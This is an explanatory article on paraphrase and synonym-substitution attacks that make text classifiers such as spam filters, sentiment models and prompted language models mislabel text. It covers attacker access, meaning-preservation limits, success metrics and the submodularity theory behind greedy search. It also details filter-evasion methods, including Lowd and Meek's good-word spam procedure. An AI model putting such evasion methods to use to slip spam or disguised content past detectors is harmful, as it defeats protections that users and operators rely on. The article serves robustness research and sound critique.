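# Paraphrase and discrete-optimisation attacks on text classifiers, and whether they preserve meaning

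## What a rewording attack on a text classifier is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters sort email into spam and legitimate mail, sentiment classifiers mark a review as positive or negative, and fake-news detectors mark an article as real or fake. A rewording attack changes a text's wording to make the classifier put it in the wrong class, while trying to preserve the text's meaning. Software can do this automatically by listing possible replacements for each word or sentence and searching the combinations for one that changes the assigned class. Researchers call this search discrete optimisation because it chooses among separate options rather than from a continuous range.

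The changes can be slight. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, searched over paraphrases of both words and sentences, and printed one result for each of the three tasks above. A long, affectionate review of a dog groomer went from 100% positive to 100% negative after the attack reworded a sentence about prices, turning "the big name conglomerates out there" into "the big names below". A story about a driver who stopped for a burger during a police chase went from 100% fake to 77% real after edits such as "drive-thru" to "drive-through". A message on a programming mailing list went from 100% legitimate to 100% spam, partly because the attack changed "construct" to "build". The percentages are the classifiers' confidence scores.

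### How words become numbers

The naive Bayes spam filter, one of the oldest text classifiers, shows most plainly why rewording works. As Lowd and Meek explain in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, such a filter amounts to a list of weights and a threshold. The weight of a word is

log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ],

that is, the logarithm of how much more often the word turns up in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter adds the weights of the words in a message to a constant for how common spam is overall, and if the total passes the threshold, the message goes to the spam folder. Suppose a word appears in 2% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail. Its weight is log 20, or about 3. A synonym that is equally common in both has weight 0, so one swap takes 3 off the total while the reader gets the same sales pitch. Nothing in the sum stands for what the message means.

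Neural-network classifiers usually start from embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a text, built so that similar items get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. The lists (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way and score 1, (1, 2) and (2, 1) score 0.8, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a word's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity as its candidate replacements. Among the resulting sentences, it keeps the one whose embedding is closest to the original's.

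Some of the classifiers that Liang and colleagues attack are large language models prompted to pick a label. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* that such a model may answer "Happy" when its list of emotions includes "Joy" but not "Happy". An attacker then needs a rule for deciding whether the answer has really changed.

### Adversarial examples in images and in text

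An adversarial example is an altered input that the classifier gets wrong although the correct answer is the same as before. The classifier under attack is called the victim model. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular one. With only two classes, the two kinds of attack are the same.

In images, the change can be too small to see. A pixel's brightness is a number, and an attacker can change thousands of these numbers by tiny amounts, following the gradient (the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest). The altered picture looks identical to the original, so it clearly still shows the same thing.

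Any change to a text is visible. There is no intermediate word between "film" and "films", and a reader who compares the two versions can always find the difference. In an example from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a one-line review advises people to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" flipped the prediction of BERT, a widely used neural language model. This change is harmless, but someone has to judge that, as they do for every other rewrite an attack produces.

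Attacks on text are older than attacks on image networks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the start of the field to 2004, with work on spam, and object to the common date of 2014. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between filter and spammer. In one version, the spammer could replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. On a collection with 481 spam messages, this raised the number that a naive Bayes filter missed from 94 to 408. In 2007, Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, tested automatic synonym swaps on filters in everyday use. Out of 100 spam messages, the number missed rose from 25 to 53 for the filter DSPAM, but only from 15 to 23 for Gmail. They had already found that choosing synonyms is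 difficult because words can have several senses. WordNet lists five for "car", including the cabin of a lift. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep image classifiers fail on imperceptibly altered pictures, and coined the term "adversarial example". Jia and Liang applied the idea to neural language systems in 2017 by inserting extra sentences into reading-comprehension passages. In Morris and colleagues' classification, the attacks of 2018 include synonym substitution by Alzantot and colleagues, sentence paraphrases that Iyyer and colleagues produced with neural translation systems, and rewriting rules by Ribeiro and colleagues.

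### What the attacker can see

*destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla-language models, sorts text attacks by whether they change characters, words or sentences, and by how much access the attacker has to the victim model. That access greatly affects how hard it is to search for a successful attack.

A white-box attacker has the model itself. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes the training data and the architecture in what such an attacker knows. The attacker can compute how sensitive the score is to each word's embedding, and so find the words worth changing before trying any replacements. Lei and colleagues use gradients in this way. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer is also a white-box attacker, who knows every probability in the filter. Few real attackers have this much access, but the main reason to assume it, which NIST gives, is to test a system against the worst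 case.

Attackers who cannot see inside the victim model have to send it texts and observe its output. Each run of the model on one text is a query. With score-based access, also known as soft-label access, the attacker gets the model's confidence along with its answer. If replacing "riveting" with "absorbing" moves a review from 96% positive to 81%, the attacker knows that the swap helped and can build on it. With decision-based or hard-label access, the output is "positive" both times, and the attacker cannot tell a useful swap from a useless one until the label flips. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) describes using few queries as the central design aim in the hard-label setting. Liang and colleagues consider this setting the most realistic and compare attacks on a budget of 100 queries.

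An attacker who sees only a filter's labels can still learn a good deal about it, as Lowd and Meek showed with spam filters. Their procedure starts with a legitimate message and a spam message. It removes words from the legitimate message and then adds words from the spam, one at a time, until the filter just barely labels the message spam. The attacker then adds dictionary words to this message, one per query. Any word that makes the filter label it legitimate again is a "good" word that will help disguise other spam. With word lists found through queries, adding 30 words got half of the previously blocked spam past either of the two filters they tested. Attackers who sent no queries and guessed good words by comparing ordinary English with spam needed up to 150 words for the same result, using the best word source for each filter. Adding random dictionary words made the mail look more like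 spam, probably because so many spammers were already padding their messages with them.

The guessing works because even an outsider knows something about the classifier. Biggio and Roli object to the phrase "zero knowledge" because anyone attacking a spam filter knows that it filters spam, and so knows roughly what data it was trained on. An attacker can therefore train a stand-in model, attack that, and hope that the rewrites also fool the real one. Wang and colleagues did this using 50 texts and the real model's labels for them. With one query to the real model per attacked text, they changed its answer in up to 50.81% of cases.

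### Four requirements on the rewritten text

An attacker could always change a classifier's answer by replacing the whole text, so Morris and colleagues define a successful attack as a goal plus constraints. The goal is for the model to err in the way the attacker wants. The constraints compare the rewrite with the original, and the rewrite must satisfy every constraint the attacker has adopted. Morris and colleagues distinguish four kinds of constraint and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

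The rewrite should keep the meaning, so changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" fails. It should be grammatical, which "Shall I compares thee" is not, though its meaning is clear. It should overlap with the original, without too many changed characters. A common measure is edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. "conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day" has a large edit distance from the original. The rewrite should also not arouse suspicion. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning and most of the wording, but Shakespeare never wrote "gonna", so a reader may guess that somebody has tampered with the line.

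Which of these requirements matter depends on who is attacking and why. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a detector needs good grammar, while people who share pirated PDFs don't mind obvious signs of tampering as long as the content is intact. A sentence that would pass in a young child's homework might look suspicious in an academic paper. Attacks that misspell words don't guarantee correct grammar, and attacks that paraphrase whole sentences don't guarantee overlap with the source, because a good paraphrase may share few words with it. A rewording attack must always preserve meaning, but Morris and colleagues found that two well-known synonym attacks often fail to do so.

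A changed answer is an error only if the correct class has stayed the same, a condition known as label preservation. Many attacks preserve meaning to ensure this, and it usually works. Morris and colleagues give an exception in which a classifier sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label, in which case the classifier is correct to change its answer.

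A rewording can also change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. In the mailing-list message from Lei and colleagues, "Please consult" came before a reference to a book by John M. Chambers. The attack changed this to "Contact", which sends the reader to the author instead of the book. The change doesn't make the message spam, so the classifier's mistake is real, but the advice is different. That may be good enough for measuring how reliable a spam filter is. A real spammer has to be stricter about meaning because, as Dalvi and colleagues observe, there is no point in disguising an email so thoroughly that it no longer sells the product.

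### Counting successes

Two numbers summarise how an attack went. Take 1,000 test texts, of which the classifier gets 900 right before anyone interferes. The attack skips the other 100, which are wrong already, and finds answer-changing rewrites for 450 of the 900. Then

attack success rate = 450 / 900 = 50%,

after-attack accuracy = (900 − 450) / 1,000 = 45%.

Attack success rate is a share of the texts attacked, while after-attack accuracy is a share of all the texts, so the two need not add up to 100%. After-attack accuracy is the original accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that fail, so an original accuracy of 90% and a success rate of 50% give 0.90 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.45. You can therefore tell little about an attack from after-attack accuracy alone. A classifier that starts at 60% and loses a quarter of its correct answers also ends at 45%.

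Both numbers also depend on which rewrites the attack accepts. Attacks typically filter rewrites with automatic tests, such as a minimum cosine similarity to the original, and a rewrite that changes the classifier's answer counts as a success only if it passes. Loosening a filter can therefore raise the success rate without any improvement in the search, and some of the extra successes may no longer mean the same thing as the original text.

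## Stating the attack as an optimisation problem, and what can be proved about it

Lei and colleagues stated the rewording attack as a maximisation problem to study how close a quick search gets to the best possible rewrite. They claimed to prove, for two simplified neural networks, that a greedy search, which makes the best single change at each step, achieves at least 63% of what the best rewrite would achieve. One of the theorems is false as stated, although a weaker version holds. Neither theorem applies to the networks they went on to attack.

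### The search problem

Lei and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence "I like to eat lunch in this cafe". Each word has at most k − 1 possible replacements, numbered from 1, and 0 means leaving the word unchanged.

| Word | Replacements | Options, counting the original |
|---|---|---|
| I | none | 1 |
| like | fancy, love, adore | 4 |
| to | none | 1 |
| eat | have, get | 3 |
| lunch | food, brunch | 3 |
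| in | from, at | 3 |
| this | the, that | 3 |
| cafe | restaurant, cafeteria, eatery | 4 |

A list of eight numbers, called the index vector, then describes a complete rewrite. The vector [0, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0, 0, 3] stands for "I love to have brunch in this eatery". Multiplying the number of options at each position gives 1 × 4 × 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 1,296 possible sentences, including the original.

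The attacker may change at most m words. With m = 2, only 96 of the 1,296 sentences are left, but in longer texts the limit is little help. If a review has 100 words with 15 replacements each, and the attacker may change 20 of them, there are more than 10⁴⁴ possible rewrites. The attacker wants the one that the victim model scores highest for the target class:

maximise C(T_l(x)) over all index vectors l with at most m non-zero entries.

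In this formula, x is the original text, T_l(x) is the rewrite that l describes, and C is the victim model's score for the target class. The formula also covers attacks that replace characters or whole sentences, and Lei and colleagues suggest using it for malware too, with pieces of code in place of words.

The formula has no term for meaning. Only the lists of replacements and the limit m protect the meaning, and replacements that each suit their own word can still combine into a bad sentence. One of the 1,296 sentences, "I adore to get food from that restaurant", uses six swaps from the lists but seems to be about takeaway. If the attacker may change six words and this sentence scores highest, a perfect search will return it.

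Lei and colleagues then restate the problem in terms of sets. For any set S of word positions, let

f(S) = the highest score C reachable by changing only words in S.

The attacker looks for the set S of at most m positions that maximises f(S). Adding a position to S can never lower f(S), because the attacker can leave the extra word unchanged. This makes f monotone.

This version is stated as a choice of which words to change, but computing f still involves choosing their replacements. To find f for "like" and "cafe", the attacker has to run the model on 4 × 4 = 16 sentences, unless they know something about the model that rules some of them out. For 20 words with 15 replacements each, the number is 16²⁰, or about 10²⁴.

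### Why no quick search is known that always finds the best rewrite

Lei and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard. This means that a method that always solved it quickly (in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length) would also quickly solve a large family of difficult problems, and nobody knows such a method. Their proof uses one member of this family, the subset-sum problem, which is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target.

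Take the numbers 4, 7 and 9 and the target 13. Imagine a three-word text and a classifier that turns each word into a number and adds them up. The original words count as 4, 7 and 9, and each has one replacement, which counts as 0. Let the classifier's score be

−(total − 13)².

The original text has a total of 20 and a score of −49. Replacing the second word gives 4 + 0 + 9 = 13 and a score of 0, the highest possible. Replacing a word removes its number from the sum, so some rewrite scores 0 exactly when some of the numbers add up to 13. Anyone who could always find the best rewrite quickly could therefore answer every subset-sum question quickly.

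The printed proof mistakenly uses the largest squared distance from the target where the argument needs the smallest. With this corrected, the score above curves downwards, whereas Lei and colleagues state their result for convex functions, which curve upwards like a bowl. Their claim is still true, because the score can be made convex by adding M × uᵢ(uᵢ − sᵢ) for each word, where uᵢ is the number that word i currently counts as and sᵢ is the number it originally counted as. This term is 0 whether the attacker keeps the word or replaces it, so no text's score changes. The function as a whole is convex once M is at least as large as the number of words.

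In this construction the attacker may change every word, so choosing S is trivial and the only hard part is evaluating f. Lei and colleagues claim that greedy search runs in polynomial time when f has diminishing returns, but this is true only if the attacker can evaluate f efficiently.

The problem is NP-hard in general, but many cases are easy. A naive Bayes spam filter adds up one weight per word, so a spammer allowed m swaps can find the best set of swaps by choosing the best replacement for each word separately, then making the m swaps that lower the total most.

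### Treating the network as a sum

An attacker can get the same convenience from a neural network by pretending that it is a sum as well. The first-order approximation replaces the network's score with a straight-line estimate around the original text:

C(rewrite) ≈ C(original) + Σ gᵢ · (v′ᵢ − vᵢ).

Here vᵢ is the embedding of word i, v′ᵢ is the embedding of its replacement, and gᵢ is the gradient of the score with respect to vᵢ. Each changed word contributes its own term, so the attacker can again pick the best replacement for each word and keep the m largest gains. This requires one gradient computation and some sorting.

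The estimate is accurate only for small moves, and Lei and colleagues point out that the embeddings of two synonyms can be quite far apart. It can also fail because many networks use the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and so has a kink at 0. Suppose part of a network computes max(0, z − 1), where z starts at 0 and each of two word swaps adds 1 to it. The gradient at the start is 0, so the estimated effect of each swap is 0, but together the swaps raise the output from 0 to 1.

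Lei and colleagues compared a gradient attack of this type (Gong et al., 2018) with a greedy search that ran the model on every candidate (Kuleshov et al., 2018). Both attacks targeted a convolutional network and could change up to 20% of the words in a Yelp review. The gradient attack succeeded on 9.1% of the reviews and the greedy search on 45.0%.

### Diminishing returns

Greedy search comes with a guarantee if f has diminishing returns. The technical term is submodular. A function f is submodular if, for every set X, every larger set Y that contains X, and every word i outside Y,

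f(X with i) − f(X) ≥ f(Y with i) − f(Y).

If one attacker can change only some of the words that another can, being allowed to change one more word must help the first attacker at least as much as the second.

The guarantee follows in a few lines. Let G be the most that any m words can gain over the original score, and suppose the search has gained g so far. Adding all m of the best words to the current set would bring the gain to at least G, since f is monotone. With diminishing returns, the separate gains of those m words must add up to at least the missing G − g, so at least one of the words gains (G − g)/m by itself. Greedy search takes the best word available and therefore closes at least 1/m of the gap at every step. After m steps, the remaining gap is at most

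(1 − 1/m)ᵐ × G,

which is always less than G/e, or about 37% of G. Greedy search has therefore secured at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved this in 1978, and Lei and colleagues rely on their result.

The kinked unit above shows how greedy search can fail without diminishing returns. Neither swap improves the objective alone, so greedy search may never make the first one and reach the pair that does.

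### The two theorems

Lei and colleagues argue that diminishing returns are a natural assumption for text classifiers, and support this with two theorems.

Theorem 1 is about a word-level convolutional network. Such a network has a number of filters, each of which gives a number to every window of h neighbouring words. For each filter, the network keeps only the highest number found anywhere in the text, a step called max pooling. It then multiplies these numbers by weights and adds them up to get the score for the target class. Theorem 1 states that f is submodular under these conditions:

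- The score is the plain weighted sum. There is no dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random, and no softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities.
- The function that each filter applies to its result, such as ReLU, never decreases as its input grows.
- The windows don't overlap.
- None of the weights in the final sum is negative.
- No replacement lowers any filter's response compared with the original word.

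Theorem 2 is about a recurrent network, which goes through the text one word at a time and carries along a hidden state, a running record of the text so far. In this network the hidden state is a single number h. Each word is turned into a number a by the network's fixed weights, and the update is

new h = φ(w × old h + a + b).

The score is the last h multiplied by a constant. Under Theorem 2, f is submodular for text of any length if w and this constant are both positive, and if φ never decreases and is concave (never gets steeper as its input grows).

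The preprint's abstract states that the proof holds "under simplifying assumption". The abstract of the published version by Lei and colleagues omits those words and states that f is submodular "for some popular neural network text classifiers".

### A counterexample to Theorem 1

Theorem 1 fails once a word has two alternatives. The following counterexample doesn't come from a published paper, but it can be checked by hand.

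Take a network with three filters and windows of one word. Each filter has weight 1 in the final sum and stands at 0 for the original text. The text has three words that the attacker can change:

- Word A has one replacement, which raises filter 1 to 1.
- Word C has one replacement, which raises filter 2 to 1.
- Word B has two replacements. One raises filters 1 and 2 to 1 together, and the other raises only filter 3 to 1.

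All the conditions hold, because one-word windows can't overlap, the weights are positive, and no replacement lowers any filter's output. The values of f are as follows.

| Words the attacker may change | Filters at 1 after the best rewrite | f |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| A, B | 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 2 |
| A, C | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| B, C | 1 and 2, or 2 and 3 | 2 |
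| A, B, C | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |

Adding A to {B} gains 2 − 2 = 0, but adding A to the larger set {B, C} gains 3 − 2 = 1. The gain has grown, so f is not submodular. A greedy search that starts with B and stops when no single addition increases f ends at 2, because adding either A or C to {B} gains nothing.

The trouble is that the best replacement for B depends on what else the attacker may change. On its own, B does most by raising filters 1 and 2. Once A and C can take care of those, B is better used on filter 3. The proof by Lei and colleagues first fixes a replacement for every word already in the set, and shows correctly that a further swap then has diminishing returns. It then moves from fixed replacements to f, and goes wrong by treating two quantities as equal:

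f(S with i) − f(S), the difference between two best scores, and

the largest gain that changing word i brings to any one rewrite of S.

Only the first of these is the gain in f, and the second can be larger. For S = {B} and i = A, the first is 0. The second is 1, because changing A takes the score from 1 to 2 when B has raised only filter 3. But an attacker who could change only B would not have chosen that rewrite, because a different change to B scores higher.

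The theorem is true when each word has a single alternative and each window covers one word. No replacement lowers any filter and no weight is negative, so the best rewrite for S changes every word in S. The value of each filter is then the largest in a list of numbers. Adding a word to S raises that value by the amount the word's number exceeds the current largest, or leaves it unchanged if the number is smaller. The largest number never falls as S grows, so the gain from adding a given word never increases. Each filter therefore has diminishing returns, and so does a sum of filters with non-negative weights.

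Lei and colleagues also allow windows of several words, and write that the proof is essentially the same. It would be if the attacker replaced whole windows at a time, but the theorem can fail when one window holds two replaceable words, even with one alternative per word. With the kinked unit from earlier as the filter, the score is 0 for the original text, 0 after either swap alone and 1 after both, so the second swap raises the score more than the first.

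### Choosing pairs instead of words

The result for several alternatives can be partly repaired if the attacker chooses pairs of a word and its replacement, such as (cafe, eatery), rather than choosing a word and leaving its replacement open. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) states the attack this way. There are more pairs than words, and the attacker can choose at most one pair for each word.

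Under the conditions of Theorem 1, including one-word windows, the score is submodular over pairs, by the same argument as for single alternatives. Each filter's value is the largest number among the chosen pairs and the original words, and adding a pair can't raise that maximum by more after other pairs have been added than before. The counterexample no longer applies, because the two replacements for B are now separate items, with no hidden switching between them.

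However, allowing only one replacement per word weakens the guarantee for greedy search. This rule is a matroid constraint, as is the limit of m changes. Under a matroid constraint, any subset of an allowed set is also allowed, and a smaller allowed set can always be extended with some item from a larger one. Greedy search is then guaranteed only half the best possible gain. Buchbinder, Feldman and Garg (2018), in *Deterministic (1/2 + ε)-Approximation for Submodular Maximization over a Matroid*, attribute this result to Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher in 1978. Liu and colleagues give greedy search a guarantee of 1 − 1/e for their problem, but that guarantee is for problems where the only limit is the number of items.

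A network with two filters shows that greedy search can reach little more than half the best possible total. Suppose changing word B can raise filter 1 to 1.01 or filter 2 to 1, and changing word A can raise filter 1 to 1. Greedy search takes the largest single gain first, so it uses B on filter 1. Changing A then adds nothing, and the search ends with a total of 1.01. Using B on filter 2 and A on filter 1 would have given 2.

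Buchbinder and Feldman (2024), in *Deterministic Algorithm and Faster Algorithm for Submodular Maximization*, restore the guarantee to as close to 1 − 1/e as desired, using a local search guided by a modified objective. A fast method is unlikely to do better in general. Chekuri, Calinescu and Vondrák (2007), in *Maximizing a Submodular Set Function subject to a Matroid Constraint*, note that exceeding 1 − 1/e in polynomial time would imply P = NP, and so polynomial-time algorithms for subset sum and every other NP-complete problem.

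Working with pairs also means the attacker never has to try every combination of replacements for a set of words, as computing f would require. At each step the attacker runs the model once for every remaining pair and picks the best one. For a text of 100 words with 15 replacements each, this takes at most 1,500 queries per step.

### Why Theorem 2 survives

The printed proof of Theorem 2 also goes from fixed replacements to f, but there the step causes no error. A word affects the recurrent network only through one number, a, and increasing a never lowers the final score. The best replacement for a word is therefore the one with the largest a, whatever the other words are. If no replacement has a larger a than the original word, the attacker keeps the original. Each word therefore has in effect one alternative, and a single query gives f(S).

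The returns diminish because φ is concave. A change early in the text passes through φ once for each remaining word before it reaches the final score, and each pass multiplies its effect by the slope of φ at that point. Other replacements raise the inputs to φ, and the slope of a concave function never increases as its input rises, so the change has the same or a smaller effect on the score.

Few networks meet this condition. ReLU is flat for negative inputs and rises for positive ones, so it gets steeper at zero and isn't concave. The other usual choices, tanh and sigmoid, are S-shaped and concave only for positive inputs. For negative inputs they get steeper, so raising the input of tanh from −2 to −1 adds 0.20 to its output, but raising it from −1 to 0 adds 0.76. An attack is likely to start on this steepening part, because the final h is near −1, the bottom of the curve, when the network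 gives the text a very low score for the target class.

*Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (2022) describes concave classifiers as rare in practice. For classifiers whose output changes smoothly enough, it replaces submodularity with a weaker property, which requires the gains from making several changes separately to add up to at least some fixed fraction of the gain from making them together. The smaller the fraction, the weaker the guarantee for greedy search. For the kinked unit the fraction is zero, because neither of the two swaps gains anything on its own.

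### How far the conditions are from real classifiers

The theorems don't cover either of the networks that Lei and colleagues attacked. The convolutional network has windows of three words, and they left dropout on at a rate of 5% during the attack. The recurrent network is an LSTM, which has extra gates that control what the hidden state retains, and its hidden state has 512 numbers instead of one. A replacement can raise some of these numbers and lower others, so the best replacement for a word can depend on its context.

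The requirement that no replacement lowers any filter's output is also hard to meet. If a network had ten filters, and a replacement were equally likely to raise or lower each one's output independently of the others, one replacement in 1,024 would qualify. A network that detects negative reviews presumably also has some filters for praise, whose weights in the "negative" score should be below zero.

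Leaving out the softmax also matters, because a guarantee proved for the score doesn't carry over to the probability. With two classes, softmax turns the difference between the two scores, known as the log-odds, into a probability along an S-shaped curve. Suppose the log-odds of the target class start at −4 and each swap adds 1. The probability of the target class then rises from 1.8% to 4.7%, 11.9%, 26.9% and 50%, so each swap raises it by more than the one before until the label flips. Greedy search still makes the same choices on either scale, since a higher score always means a higher probability.

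A search that guarantees a share of the best possible gain also may not change the label. If the target class starts at log-odds of −4, a search that achieves 63% of that gain is certain to change the label only if the best rewrite would raise the target class's probability to about 91%. If the search achieves only half the gain, the best rewrite would have to reach 98%.

### Measurements on BERT

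Liu and colleagues tested whether commonly used models show diminishing returns. In one example, they attacked a BERT model trained on IMDB film reviews, with "negative" as the target class. They measured the probability of that class with and without two replacement words, "get" and "cinema".

| | Without "get" | With "get" | Gain from "get" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without "cinema" | 2.432 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.724 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.92 × 10⁻⁶ |
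| With "cinema" | 2.664 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.141 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.77 × 10⁻⁶ |

The gain from "get" is about 1.6 times as large once "cinema" is in place, so the function is not submodular. Softmax accounts for only a small part of this increase, and the rest comes from how BERT combines the two words. If the two swaps had acted independently on the log-odds, the gain in the lower row would have been about 3.20 × 10⁻⁶. Both gains are tiny, and the review's label is far from changing.

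A second example comes from *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which reports an attack on BERT using the text "arguably the year's silliest movie". Changing "silliest" to "weirdest" raised the probability of a wrong answer from 0.0041 to 0.0322, a gain of 0.0281. With "arguably" already changed to "probably", the same swap raised it from 0.0020 to 0.0044, a gain of 0.0024. The second gain is smaller, as submodularity requires, but the paper prints the two gains the wrong way round and presents the example as a violation.

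Their figures show that adding a swap can lower the score, since "probably" by itself cut the probability of an error from 0.0041 to 0.0020. The function therefore isn't monotone over pairs, and the guarantee of one half needs it to be. The function f of Lei and colleagues is monotone by definition, because it lets the attacker leave a word alone.

In the paper on combinatorial optimisation, Liu and colleagues also checked 300 randomly chosen texts to see how common violations are: 100 news items classified by a word-level convolutional network, 100 film-review sentences classified by a bidirectional LSTM, and 100 IMDB reviews classified by BERT. Only one text, a film-review sentence, had a submodular objective. None of the news items did, even though their classifier belongs to the family that Theorem 1 is about. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*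 (2019) gives a counterexample to submodularity for a comparable objective in attacks on images.

A single violation among a text's possible rewrites, even one as small as the one with "get" and "cinema", is enough to fail the check. Greedy search may still do well on a function that fails. Liu and colleagues compared greedy search with their own local search, which can also undo or exchange earlier swaps, in six attacks on BERT and the two-way LSTM. The largest difference was for BERT on IMDB reviews, where greedy search succeeded 91.21% of the time and local search 94.16%. In the other five attacks, greedy search was less than 0.7 percentage points behind.

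## The attack of Lei and colleagues, step by step

The attack by Lei and colleagues first rewrites whole sentences, then replaces single words, and stops once the victim model's score for the target class passes 0.7. Against typical networks of 2018, it cut accuracy from over 93% to between 16.5% and 48.6%. The rewrites read better than those of two earlier attacks, but several of the samples printed in the paper no longer make the same claim as the original.

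### Where the replacements come from

For sentences, the attack uses a ready-made paraphrase model from the ParaNMT-50M project. For that project, Wieting and Gimpel (2017) built a collection of more than 50 million pairs of English sentences. They took Czech sentences that already had English translations, used a neural network to translate the Czech into English again, and paired the two English versions, such as "greetings, all!" and "hello everyone!" A model trained on such pairs can paraphrase new sentences.

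Not all the pairs are good paraphrases. Two annotators checked 100 pairs from each of five bands of an automatic similarity score. In the top band, 86 pairs had the same meaning apart from unimportant details. In the next band, 56 did, and most of the others left out or slightly changed something important. Wieting and Gimpel estimate that about 30 million pairs are strong paraphrases. Much of the Czech–English material is film subtitles, and the translations can be free. One pair matches "so, what's half an hour?" with "half an hour won't kill you." A model trained on such pairs probably learns to paraphrase somewhat loosely too.

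The attack takes a word's nearest neighbours among the Paragram-SL999 embeddings, which have 300 numbers per word. Ordinary embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, so opposites such as "hot" and "cold" can be neighbours. *From Paraphrase Database to Compositional Paraphrase Model and Back* (2015), the source of the Paragram embeddings, addresses this by training ordinary embeddings further on word pairs from the Paraphrase Database, a collection of 220 million paraphrase pairs extracted from translated texts.

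Each sentence and each word gets at most 15 candidates.

### Filtering the candidates

A candidate must be similar enough to whatever it replaces. Lei and colleagues measure this with the Word Mover's Distance, which treats words as points in embedding space and finds the smallest total distance needed to move the words of one sentence to those of the other. For two single words, it is the distance between their embeddings.

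The pseudocode sets an upper limit of 0.75 on this distance, but according to a footnote, the software returns a similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and 0 for unrelated ones. The rule must therefore be a similarity of at least 0.75. Applying the printed condition to these scores would discard the closest paraphrases and keep the least similar ones.

Word replacements also have to pass a language model, a program that estimates how probable a text is. Lei and colleagues trained it on the same texts as the victim model. If P is the estimated probability, a swap that turns text x into x′ passes when

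|ln P(x) − ln P(x′)| ≤ 2,

so the new text may be at most e², or about 7.4, times more or less probable than the old one. The pseudocode leaves out the logarithms. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so without the logarithms every swap would pass. For emails, Lei and colleagues switched this filter off, because the messages contained too many corrupted words for the language model to be of use.

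In the pseudocode, the language model checks word swaps but not sentence paraphrases. It checks each swap separately against the text produced by the sentence step. No filter checks several swaps together or compares the finished text with the original.

### Replacing sentences

The sentence step is a greedy search. The attack tries every paraphrase of every sentence, one at a time, runs the victim model on each resulting text, and keeps the text with the highest score for the target class. It repeats this until the score passes 0.7 or it has replaced the maximum share of sentences, which is 20% in news articles and Yelp reviews and 60% in emails. For a review of ten sentences with 15 paraphrases each, choosing one replacement takes 150 queries. This step needs only the model's scores, so an attacker without access to the network's internals could also use it.

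The unchanged text isn't among the options, so the attack has to replace a sentence even when every paraphrase lowers the score. The pseudocode also updates the text after trying each sentence, instead of after trying them all. A literal implementation could rewrite every sentence before first checking the allowance.

### Replacing words, five at a time

If the score is still no higher than 0.7, the attack goes on to single words. For each word i it computes

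pᵢ = ‖∇ᵢC‖,

the length of the gradient of the score C with respect to that word's embedding. A large pᵢ means that a small movement of the embedding could change the score a lot. The attack takes the five words with the largest values and tries every combination of their candidates, including combinations that leave some of the five words alone. It keeps the best text, computes new gradients and picks five words again, until the score passes 0.7 or it has changed 20% of the words.

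Lei and colleagues adapted this from the Gauss–Southwell rule in numerical optimisation, which adjusts the variable with the largest gradient first. The attack uses the gradient only to choose which words to try replacing. The gradient's length doesn't indicate direction, and a very sensitive word may have no candidate replacement that moves the score the right way. The attack checks this by running the model on real replacements, so it doesn't depend on the linear estimates that make purely gradient-based attacks inaccurate.

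Testing combinations can also find swaps that work only together, but the attack may still miss them because it relies on the gradient to pick words. With the kinked unit from the previous section, where two swaps have an effect only as a pair, the gradient is zero at both words, so it gives the attack no basis for picking either.

All this testing can be expensive. With 15 candidates, each of the five words has 16 options, so one round may require

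16⁵ = 1,048,576 texts.

A greedy search that changed the same five words one after another would need at most 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 225 texts. The attack can't have run a million texts per round, because the slides for a 2019 talk by Lei and colleagues give its running time on news articles as 0.31 seconds. Most words probably keep only a few candidates after filtering. With three candidates plus the original word at each position, a round takes 4⁵ = 1,024 texts. The code may also use a shortcut that the paper doesn't describe.

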